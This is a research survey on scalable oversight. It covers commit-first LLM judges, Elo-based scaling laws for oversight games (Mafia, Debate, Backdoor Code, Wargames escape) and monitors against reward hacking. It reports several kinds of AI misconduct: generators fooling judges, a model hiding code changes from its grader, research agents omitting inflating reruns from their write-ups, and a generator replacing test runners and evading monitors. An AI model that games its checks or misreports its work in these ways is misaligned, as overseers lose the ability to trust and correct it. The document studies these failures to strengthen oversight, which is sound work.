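When the judge committed to its own answer first, its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the generator's answer was in its prompt throughout. This test used 128 problems with about 90 wrong answers, so the number the judge accepted fell from more than 60 to about one. A Llama judge that committed first accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. In a stricter version, the judge is never shown the generator's answer, and a separate step compares the two answers to decide whether to accept. On all 1,319 problems, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers both before and after the generator's training, and 97% of right ones.

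Zhou attributes the improvement to removing anchoring, the influence on the judge of an answer it has already seen. Extra reasoning could explain part of the improvement. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation, so it may have settled on a score before writing out any reasoning. The committing judge got 97% of its own answers right, while the same model got about 20% to 30% as a generator with reasoning suppressed, which suggests that the judge had enough tokens to work through the problems. In a later experiment, the blind judge had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode on. Separating the two explanations would require comparing both kinds of judge with the same amount of reasoning allowed.

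### A limit set by the judge's own ability

A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has produced the same wrong answer. It must therefore have failed to solve the problem, which gives Zhou's independence bound:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy

The judge solves 93% of problems correctly, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, though this bound depends on certain conditions.

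The bound depends on the judge's accuracy on problems the generator gets wrong. Zhou's handicapped generator failed on about 80% of the problems, so the judge's overall accuracy was a reasonable substitute. A strong generator fails mainly on hard problems, where the judge is likely to struggle too. If a judge solves 90% of all problems but only 30% of those the generator gets wrong, the bound is 70%, which offers little protection.

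The judge must also be as accurate when it sees the generator's answer as when it doesn't. If seeing a wrong answer makes the judge more likely to commit to the same one, a bound calculated from its blind accuracy no longer holds. Hiding the answer removes this risk. Zhou uses the condition as a test, since a judge that accepts more wrong answers than the bound allows can't be judging independently. The judge told to solve the problem first accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, 65 points above its limit of 7%. If it did solve and compare as instructed, at least 2 × 0.65² = 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of information about the generator's answer must have leaked into its own. But a judge that skipped the solving step would produce the same excess.

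The bound holds even if the two models' errors aren't independent, but shared errors push the false-positive rate up towards it. Zhou's figures imply that when the judge was wrong, it gave the generator's wrong answer about one time in six. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers, so two models are more likely to give the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

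The bound also does not cover right answers that the judge rejects. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. Zhou's judge rejected only 3% of right answers because it could solve nearly every problem. With a weaker judge, the generator would have to copy the judge's mistakes to earn the full reward.

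### The committed answer as a reward

Zhou repeated the training with the blind judge supplying the reward. In three runs, the blind judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same problems. The new reward prevented exploitation, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat. These runs had only two rounds of at most 96 steps each, and Liu's generators took several hundred steps to find their most effective exploit. However, a generator cannot persuade a judge that never reads its answer.

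A second set of runs used Gemma-3-12B as the generator. When it judged itself, three of five runs ended in exploitation, with the false-positive rate rising from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such rise. With Qwen3-4B as a blind judge, none of the three runs ended in exploitation. Because some runs without a blind judge also avoided exploitation, the answers from two of the exploited runs provide better evidence. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it read them, but 1% or fewer when it solved the problems blind.

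This judge had a third of the generator's parameters but was still the better solver under the experiment's conditions, with 93% accuracy to the generator's 24%. The result therefore does not show that commit-first judging works when the generator is more capable than the judge.

### Code and competition mathematics

Zhou also tested best-of-n selection. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench programming problems and judged them itself, while hidden tests checked whether the programs worked. As the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

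Results were similar in competition mathematics. When Ministral-3-8B wrote and judged 16 answers to each of 30 AIME problems, the gap reached 35 points. This figure is less certain because about a third of the answers had no readable final result.

The next table shows the gap, in points, on the programming problems when each judge chose among the same 16 programs. Zhou gives no figure for the ordinary judge at two of the sizes.

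| Judge | Ordinary | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 |

Two correct programs are rarely identical, so a judge could not accept a program only if it exactly matched its own. Instead, the judge sketched an algorithm and then scored the program, and the independence bound doesn't cover such a score. Committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Committing first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge, but a large gap remained. Requiring a runnable solution instead of a sketch made little difference.

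### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Much stronger models run into the same limit. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. A search scored eight programs at a time on visible tests and the judge's assessment, kept the best two as examples for the next batch, and stopped after 96 programs.

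One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own answer first, no program in either run scored highly but failed the tests.

On a second task, reading durations written as text, the method increased the number of high-scoring failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted malformed input, and in one run the search settled on programs that passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's program.

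Gozel recommends having a judge attempt the tasks before relying on it, which cost pennies here. In three attempts each, Opus solved the interval task once and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Neither solved the duration task. Only 4 of 96 programs fooled Haiku as an ordinary judge on the interval task, though this was a single run. Commit-first judging with Opus may have succeeded partly by luck, since the judge commits to one solution per run and the trial suggests that Opus often gets the interval task wrong.

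Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold in *Do Before You Judge*, which tested an earlier version of the idea by giving judges their own answers as a reference. On a broad multiple-choice test, this beat ordinary judging only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly themselves. The threshold probably differs between tasks.

Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated judges, examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found that none used it. Nine included the instruction that had failed in Zhou's test, which was to work through the problem with the answer already in view.

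The main obstacle in open-ended work is that good answers differ. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer helped a judge when only one answer was acceptable. When judges checked summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference led them to fault correct sentences more often, although under one of two scoring methods the increase could have been due to chance. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead of an answer, but leaves this to future work.

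## Predicting oversight success from the size of the gap

If exploitation depends on the capability gap, developers should be able to estimate the danger from the two models' abilities before pairing them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., NeurIPS 2025) is the most explicit mathematical version of the gap account. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer, called the Guard, and a stronger adversary, called the Houdini, and proposes a formula to predict from their abilities how often the Guard wins.

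### From ratings to win rates

The prediction uses Elo ratings, which Raychev and colleagues also used to compare stories. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If d is the adversary's rating minus the overseer's, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Under the Elo formula, an overseer with the same rating as its opponent is expected to win 50% of games. This falls to 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind, about 9% at 400 points (1/(1 + 10)), and about 1% at 800 points.

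In each game, Engels and colleagues had models play both roles against one another, and gave each model one rating as overseer and another as adversary. They measured general capability separately, using the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The capability gap here is the adversary's Arena rating minus the overseer's.

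### How general capability becomes oversight skill

A model 400 points ahead on Chatbot Arena may not be 400 points ahead at a particular oversight task. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a task changes with general capability in three stages. Below a first threshold, the model can't do the task at all, so small improvements in general capability make no difference. Between the first threshold and a second, skill rises linearly with general capability. Above the second, skill levels off because the model already performs as well as the task allows.

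They checked this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose in the middle, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

On the rising part of the line, the slope determines how much of the general gap carries over to the task. Suppose the overseer has general rating g and the adversary g + Δ. If their task ratings start from a and b and rise with slopes m and k respectively, the gap that enters the Elo formula is

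d = (b − a) + (k − m)g + kΔ

If both sides start level and both slopes are 0.5, a general gap of 400 points shrinks to 200, and the overseer's chance of success rises from 9% to 24%. If both slopes are 2, the gap grows to 800 and the chance falls to 1%.

Under this equation, whether the gap account or the critic account is right depends on the slopes, which differ from task to task. When the slopes are equal, the middle term disappears and the outcome depends on the general gap, apart from any fixed advantage the game gives one side. When the adversary's slope k is zero, Δ disappears and only the overseer's ability matters.

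### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games, which ask the overseer to make different decisions:

- In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote on which of the six players is secretly working against them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In Debate, the overseer reads three rounds of argument between two models and decides which side is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer reads a program and decides whether it contains hidden harmful behaviour. Its verdict is the majority of five attempts.
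- In Wargames, the overseer chooses actions to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

The table shows how each side's rating changed with general capability and the predicted chance of successful oversight at a general capability gap of 400 points.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Adversary's rating | Success at a gap of 400 |
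|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, a random overseer almost never wins. Elasky and colleagues cite Debate as having the highest success rate of the four, but that ranking means little because the games have such different chance levels.

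The figures for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point deficit, but this is a coincidence, because they also depend on the slopes, any advantage the game gives one side, and the option of overseeing in several steps.

Debate and Wargames fit the critic account better than the gap account, because greater capability gave the adversary little or no advantage. But the main Debate result comes from only 20 questions. More capable judges also did better on two other question sets, but on a fourth, the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat.

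In Backdoor Code, the adversary's rating rose much faster than the overseer's, but this is weaker support for the gap account than it seems. Stronger adversaries won more often only because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Once a program worked, overseers were no more likely to miss the flaw when a stronger model had written it. By contrast, *Variation in Verification* found that verifiers were more likely to miss ordinary mistakes when a stronger model had made them. The backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, so they may not have given stronger models much chance to be subtler.

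### Overseeing in steps

A developer facing a large gap could try to divide it into smaller ones. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. If this succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on until the chain reaches the target model. Overseeing the target model this way requires every step to succeed.

The trade-off is easiest to see when both slopes are 1. Let s be the adversary's advantage in task rating when the two models have equal general capability, so a negative s means that the game favours the overseer. With n equal steps, each has a task gap of s + Δ/n, and the chance that all of them succeed is

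(1 / (1 + 10^((s + Δ/n)/400)))^n

For a general gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Even game (s = 0): each step | All steps | Overseer favoured (s = −400): each step | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |

In the even game, halving the gap improves the overseer's odds at each step, but not by enough to make up for having to win twice. When the game favours the overseer, two steps give it a better overall chance of success than one, but adding a third lowers that chance.

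Engels and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of gaps. With equal slopes, they proved that one step is best when neither side has an advantage at equal capability, and their calculations showed that one step is also best in games that favour the adversary. In games that favour the overseer, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In some of these cases, nesting raised the overseer's chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

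There is a simple rule for games that strongly favour the overseer. The chance of failure at each step is then about 10^((s + Δ/n)/400), and the chance that the chain fails somewhere is about n times that. The value of s doesn't affect which n makes this smallest, and the answer is

n = Δ × ln 10 / 400

This works out to one step for every 174 points of general gap. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, so the best whole number is nine.

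In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the overseer's slope is steeper than the adversary's, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one is best for larger gaps, because the adversary's steeper slope eventually outweighs the overseer's early advantage. The success rates at a gap of 400 are calculated using the best number of steps for each game.

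Nesting doesn't prevent oversight from failing when the gap is very large. Subhash, Josh and David, three of the paper's authors, wrote in the blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* that the chance of success falls towards zero at gaps of around 1,000 points. In the paper, the success rate for Debate instead levels off near 50%, the rate for guessing.

These rates describe one pass through the chain. If developers must repeat the process for each new generation of models, and any failure is permanent, the risks accumulate. Even with a 99% chance of success on each pass, the chance of having had no failures drops below one half after 69 passes.

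### Ratings outside the tested range

The 14 models in the study had Arena ratings from 1103 (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters) to 1377 (the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT). The widest gap between any two was 274 points, so the success rates at 400 points are extrapolations. They assume that the lines don't level off, although the theory includes plateaus. The true rates would be lower than predicted if overseers plateau first, and could be higher if adversaries do.

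Arena ratings also reflect which answers people prefer, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect measure of general capability. The adversaries were ordinary models instructed to play that role, so the results may not apply to models that became deceptive through training.

### Ratings that miss differences between overseers

Later studies suggest that the Elo formula describes games better than general ratings predict who is good at them. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied a smaller version of Mafia in which a villager hears from a detective, who knows the culprit, and from the culprit, who denies it. The villager must decide which of them to believe. With p as the culprit's chance of winning, they modelled the result as

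ln(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the culprit's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at passing on the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. The Elo formula has the same form, with a constant in place of v. Across 14,000 games among ten models, the formula with v predicted held-out model combinations well, with 76.6% less squared error than always guessing 50%.

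Skill at detecting the culprit did not follow general capability, however. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was right 85.7% of the time as the villager. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, and ranked below models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A linear fit from general rating to oversight skill would badly mispredict both models. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the judges that did worse after reading a debate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. That experiment also used public leaderboards to establish that its debaters were stronger than its judges.

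An overseer's skill also depends on how developers organize its work. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) tested Claude models on checking attempts to replicate research papers against long lists of criteria. It measured their agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 when it received the criteria in small groups. The stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 when it checked all the criteria at once, and 0.75 when it did so with a computing budget equal to that of all the small groups combined.

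On clinical trials with 22 questions each, splitting the work raised the agreement of the small model Haiku 4.5 from 0.34 to 0.42 but didn't help stronger models, which could already handle 22 questions at once. In Engels and colleagues' terms, splitting an overloaded judge's work raises its task rating but not its general rating, so a prediction based only on the general gap would miss the improvement.

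### Training against a fixed critic

The most serious limitation arises when a generator trains against a frozen judge. In the four games, neither side learned from earlier rounds, so each model could have one fixed rating. Training changes the generator's rating at fooling its judge, sometimes without making the generator more capable in general.

Wang's most robust judge rejected 84% of the smaller generator's wrong answers before training, but only 53% late in training. If each wrong answer counts as one game, the Elo formula puts the judge's lead at 287 points before training and 21 points late in training. The generator had gained about 265 points at getting wrong answers accepted, without a matching gain in accuracy.

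A general capability gap measured before training could not have predicted this shift, nor could it have explained Wang's comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner. The model of Engels and colleagues could still describe a given stage of training if researchers remeasured the task ratings at that stage, but it would then no longer be a forecast.

In the four games, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, but none of them had been trained to win. When Kenton and colleagues trained models to debate, the opposing critic learned to exploit the judge when they let it write at length.

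### Whether the steps are independent

The calculation for nested oversight multiplies the chances of success at each step, which is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. They may not be independent, since Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of the three leading judges they tested. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. But these judges were tested on the same questions, whereas each overseer in a chain faces a different model, so the correlation in a chain could be lower.

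Correlated errors make a panel of judges less useful but can make a chain more likely to succeed. In the two-step example where the game favours the overseer, each step succeeds 76% of the time. The chain also succeeds 76% of the time if the two steps always succeed or fail together, but only 52% of the time if they never fail together. The formula, which assumes the steps are independent, gives 57.7%. In the even game, two steps succeed between 0% and 24% of the time, depending on how their errors are correlated, compared with 9.1% for one step. The finding that one step is best in an even game therefore depends on the assumption of independence.

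*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats multiplying the success rates of single steps as only a baseline for AI agents on long tasks, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely. In one set of repeated runs, a departure from the usual course of action was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next action would also depart from it. In the same way, an overseer in nested oversight might approve a model with a small defect that makes it a worse overseer. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. It also ignores the chance that a later overseer catches what an earlier one missed.

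*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight methods don't handle such dependence adequately. Its example is a safety assessment that combines many uncertain estimates, such as the probability that the next AI agent in a series will answer honestly. Combining them correctly requires knowing how their errors are related.

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested a chain of this kind for teaching rather than oversight. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They then used it to teach larger models, either directly or through a series of intermediate sizes in which each student taught the next. The teacher scored each token a student wrote by the probability the teacher assigned to it, without judging whether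 the answer was right.

The chains did slightly worse than direct teaching at every size. The 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 76.8% after the full chain and 77.7% when it learned directly from the smallest model. At 7 billion parameters, the chains reached 70.0% to 71.3%, compared with 72.7% for direct teaching. The 3-billion-parameter student learned slightly more from the original teacher, which solved 39.8% of the problems, than from an intermediate teacher that solved 53.0%.

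This reverses an earlier result by Burns and colleagues, who found that intermediate steps could help when a weak model taught a stronger one to solve chess puzzles. The newer study's differences are only about 1 to 3 points, and each figure comes from a single run. The students also weren't trying to deceive their teachers, so the study doesn't test whether a chain of overseers would catch a deceptive model.

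## Overseeing research-capable models with weaker trusted critics

A trusted critic is one that its overseers believe won't deceive them. Developers may have more reason to trust an older or weaker model, because they have observed it for longer and because misbehaviour in a less capable model is easier to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions, and warns that methods tested on such models may fail once models exceed human ability. But a weaker critic may also be easier to exploit. It can be honest and still approve an argument it doesn't understand, so overseers can't rely on its verdicts just because they trust its motives.

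The tension is greatest in research, where a strong model may produce experiments or arguments that the critic could not. Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models on mathematics, code or creative writing, so extending their results to research is an inference. Studies of research tasks are newer and mostly measure how well models find flaws that nobody has trained a generator to hide.

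### What developers have said

Google DeepMind's Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to reward the next generation of models, but they describe this as a best guess about the future, not the company's present practice. People would write the rules for the judging procedure, audit its results and revise the procedure, but would no longer grade the outputs.

Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded its work. The grader could have been a model or an ordinary program, but either way the generator was acting to get past it.

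Review before deployment can also miss new kinds of failure. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained to work for long periods showed failures during limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

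The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. It adds that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next. An error that a critic misses could therefore affect the model that later replaces it. Critics may also have to watch for deliberate subversion, and Anthropic reported weak evidence that its Mythos 5.1 model may be harder to monitor.

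### Research that misleads by omission

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% once the researchers excluded illegitimate improvements and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

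Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both also made existing ideas look new. Owen and Bye say the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods but left out so much that people had to check every result.

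A critic that read only these write-ups would have had little chance of noticing the problem, however capable it was. A weaker critic with the training logs might have done better. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study in which a model auditing AI-written research found known pitfalls far more often when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described. AI reviewers also read code well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of published papers, and one praised an AI reviewer for catching a problem in the code that the human reviewers had missed.

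### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, but the reviewers objected to poorly justified data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and nearly unreadable writing.

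Each agent could also send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the experts' objections, but it listed the serious ones among minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject" to work the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never rethought the research.

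The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concluded that this tool can't be trusted on its own. A generator that can consult several critics may come to rely on the most lenient one, even if no training rewards this.

Kirgis and colleagues caution that the AI reviewers may have been rejecting everything, since both papers were bad. Two papers are also too few to estimate the false-positive rate well. A critic that accepts 78% of bad papers would still reject two in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05) if its errors were independent.

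Unlike Epoch AI's agents, those studied by Kirgis and colleagues did not misreport their results. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Epoch AI's agents may have behaved differently because they had a score to raise.

### Finding flaws in other research

A larger test compares weaker and stronger critics on the same flaws. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and had Claude Opus 4.6 plant one flaw in a copy of each, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival or letting test data leak into training. The typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed 2% of it. To score on a pair, a critic had to pick the sounder version in both presentation orders, so guessing would score 25%.

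Claude Opus 5 chose correctly for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, and Opus 4.6 for 43%, even though Opus 4.6 had written the flaws. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, which lowered the scores. Based on checks by people with graduate training, they also estimate that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

More reasoning improved every model whose reasoning setting the team varied, with diminishing returns. But Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest, so longer reasoning evidently isn't enough to turn a weak critic into a strong one on this task.

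The weaker judges had often noticed the flaw. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one of the two orders, its reasoning in that order identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Judges erred partly by favoring a flawed design because it was more detailed, followed common practice or gave a plausible reason for its choices. A generator rewarded for approval could easily learn to give its designs all three features.

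In practice, a critic usually has one proposal and no sound version to compare it with. All the models did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when they scored each proposal separately. Opus 5 was still the best, but it scored the sound version higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into real papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two open reviewers specially trained on machine-learning papers found fewer than 5%, even when the errors were blatant. These systems differ in more than capability, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

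Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2025 test on errors serious enough for a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of any model's alarms were correct. In a 2026 test, the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. In another test, models found nearly all the flaws planted in statistical scripts, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

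### A critic that solves one question in ten

Commit-first judging protects well against persuasion but works poorly when the critic is much weaker than the generator. To illustrate, without experimental data on research, suppose a generator produces 100 findings, 40 of them correct, and a commit-first critic accepts a finding only if it has already reached the same one. Suppose also that the critic has the same chance of solving each question, and that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in six, roughly the rate implied by Zhou's mathematics results.

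| Questions the critic solves | Correct findings accepted (of 40) | Wrong findings accepted (of 60) | Share of accepted findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 1 | 97% |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 31% |

The weakest critic accepts only 10% of the correct findings, and a smaller share of its selection is correct than the 40% in the original pool. Coincidental matches might be much rarer on open research questions, which have many possible wrong answers. If the models agreed on a wrong answer one time in 100, the weakest critic would accept about half a wrong finding on average. 88% of what it accepted would then be correct, but it would still reject 36 of the 40 correct findings.

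The critic would do somewhat better if the generator had also solved the questions the critic could solve. But even if the generator had solved all ten, the critic would accept only a quarter of the correct findings. Used for training, such a critic would give the generator almost no reward for discoveries the critic couldn't make itself, which are the main reason to use a stronger model. The independence bound is not reassuring either, because it allows this critic to accept up to 90% of wrong findings.

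### Monitors of different strengths

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests and earn full marks with code that didn't work. A separate monitor checked each answer for cheating and penalized those it flagged. The study varied the monitor's strength by giving the same instructions to Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

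All four critics were similarly accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. With the loophole closed, the generator trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3-235B. Adding reasoning made Qwen3-235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate. The experiments on reasoning judges also found mixed effects.

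The study can't show whether exploitation depends on the capability gap or on the critic itself, because it varied only the monitor and used none weaker than the generator. The monitor Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the generator, yet its accuracy fell by 43% over three runs. The other monitors' accuracy fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs, although the generator had never trained against them. The generator evaded the monitors with simple devices, such as adding an explanation after the code, which appeared in 29% of cheating answers, compared with 5% without a monitor.

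Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random. Monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a generator to learn. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. A successful cheat earned 3.5 before any penalty, so a penalty of 3 points makes cheating less profitable than honesty only if the monitor catches at least 75% of cheats:

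3.5 − 3 × 0.75 = 1.25

A real monitor may start above such a threshold and fall below it as the generator learns which cheats it misses.

### Reviewing finished research once

In a one-off review, a critic's reliability depends mainly on the errors the generator already makes. Developers can measure it by testing the critic on a fair sample of the current generator's outputs, if someone can tell which outputs are right. If a critic accepts none of 60 outputs known to be wrong, its false-positive rate is probably below 5%, since a critic with a 5% rate would accept none of them only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample must also include correct work, which Kirgis and colleagues lacked. Collecting 60 research papers that experts have checked in depth would be expensive, and the result would apply only to the generator that wrote them.

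Splitting a claim into parts can reduce how much the critic has to understand. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Code found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers when it followed a structured procedure and 29% when it reviewed freely. On machine-learning papers, it found 73% with the procedure and 34% without it. It found 91% of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing and running its own checks. Ebadian and colleagues found that judges improved when told which kind of flaw to look for, though a reviewer of new research wouldn't have this information.

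Splitting a research task into parts works only if the critic can judge each part and there is a sound way to combine the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI safety research may not always meet either condition. One part might be to decide how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about an ordinary model, which experts may disagree about. Combining the answers is also difficult if ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe but all rely on the same assumption. If each paper alone halved the odds that the model was dangerous, ten independent papers would divide those odds by 1,024, but ten papers that were all right or all wrong together would only halve them.

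Developers could also use a strong opposing critic to look for faults while the trusted one gives the verdict. Ebadian and colleagues gave judges separate written reviews of both proposals, which improved accuracy more for Claude Opus 4.7 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trusted critic must still be able to check the objections, as the debate experiments showed. An objection that identifies a faulty line of code or a missing training run is easier to check than one about whether a research question matters. The strong critic also needs an incentive to report real faults, and it may share the generator's blind spots if both are versions of the same model.

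If developers send work back until the critic approves it, adding caveats like those from the agents in Kirgis et al. could make a paper easier to approve without improving the research.

### Training on the verdict

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But their AI reviewers had not judged work from a generator trained to satisfy them, so even a record of accurate verdicts would not show how the reviewers would perform as a reward signal.

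To detect exploitation during training, developers need a gold standard, which for research means verified results that the generator has never seen. Epoch AI's comparison soon became less useful because newer models had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly recreating that method without acknowledging the source. Unpublished papers like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study avoid this problem until they become public.

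Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key on tasks that lack one. This works for research on smaller models, but developers training their strongest model may have no stronger judge. Liu and colleagues' generator also fooled a gold judge that had played no direct part in its training, so people would still need to read some outputs.

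Updating the critic is another option, but it requires reliable labels for the generator's latest work. Wong and colleagues tested a version of this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activity. They trained it on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. The probe prevented cheating when they repeated those runs with the data in the same order. When the order changed, it still suppressed cheating, but the generator's internal activity shifted in ways that made the probe less reliable. An update may therefore protect against the exploits in its training data without making the critic robust in general. Developers would also have to establish again that they can trust the updated critic.

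Limiting optimization means making the generator respond less strongly to the critic or stopping training earlier. Wong and colleagues found that small penalties did not stop cheating, while large ones reduced it but encouraged evasion. Under the strongest penalty, which had double weight and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping suspicious answers from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped generators from shifting their internal activity to avoid probes but gave no benefit with language-model judges.

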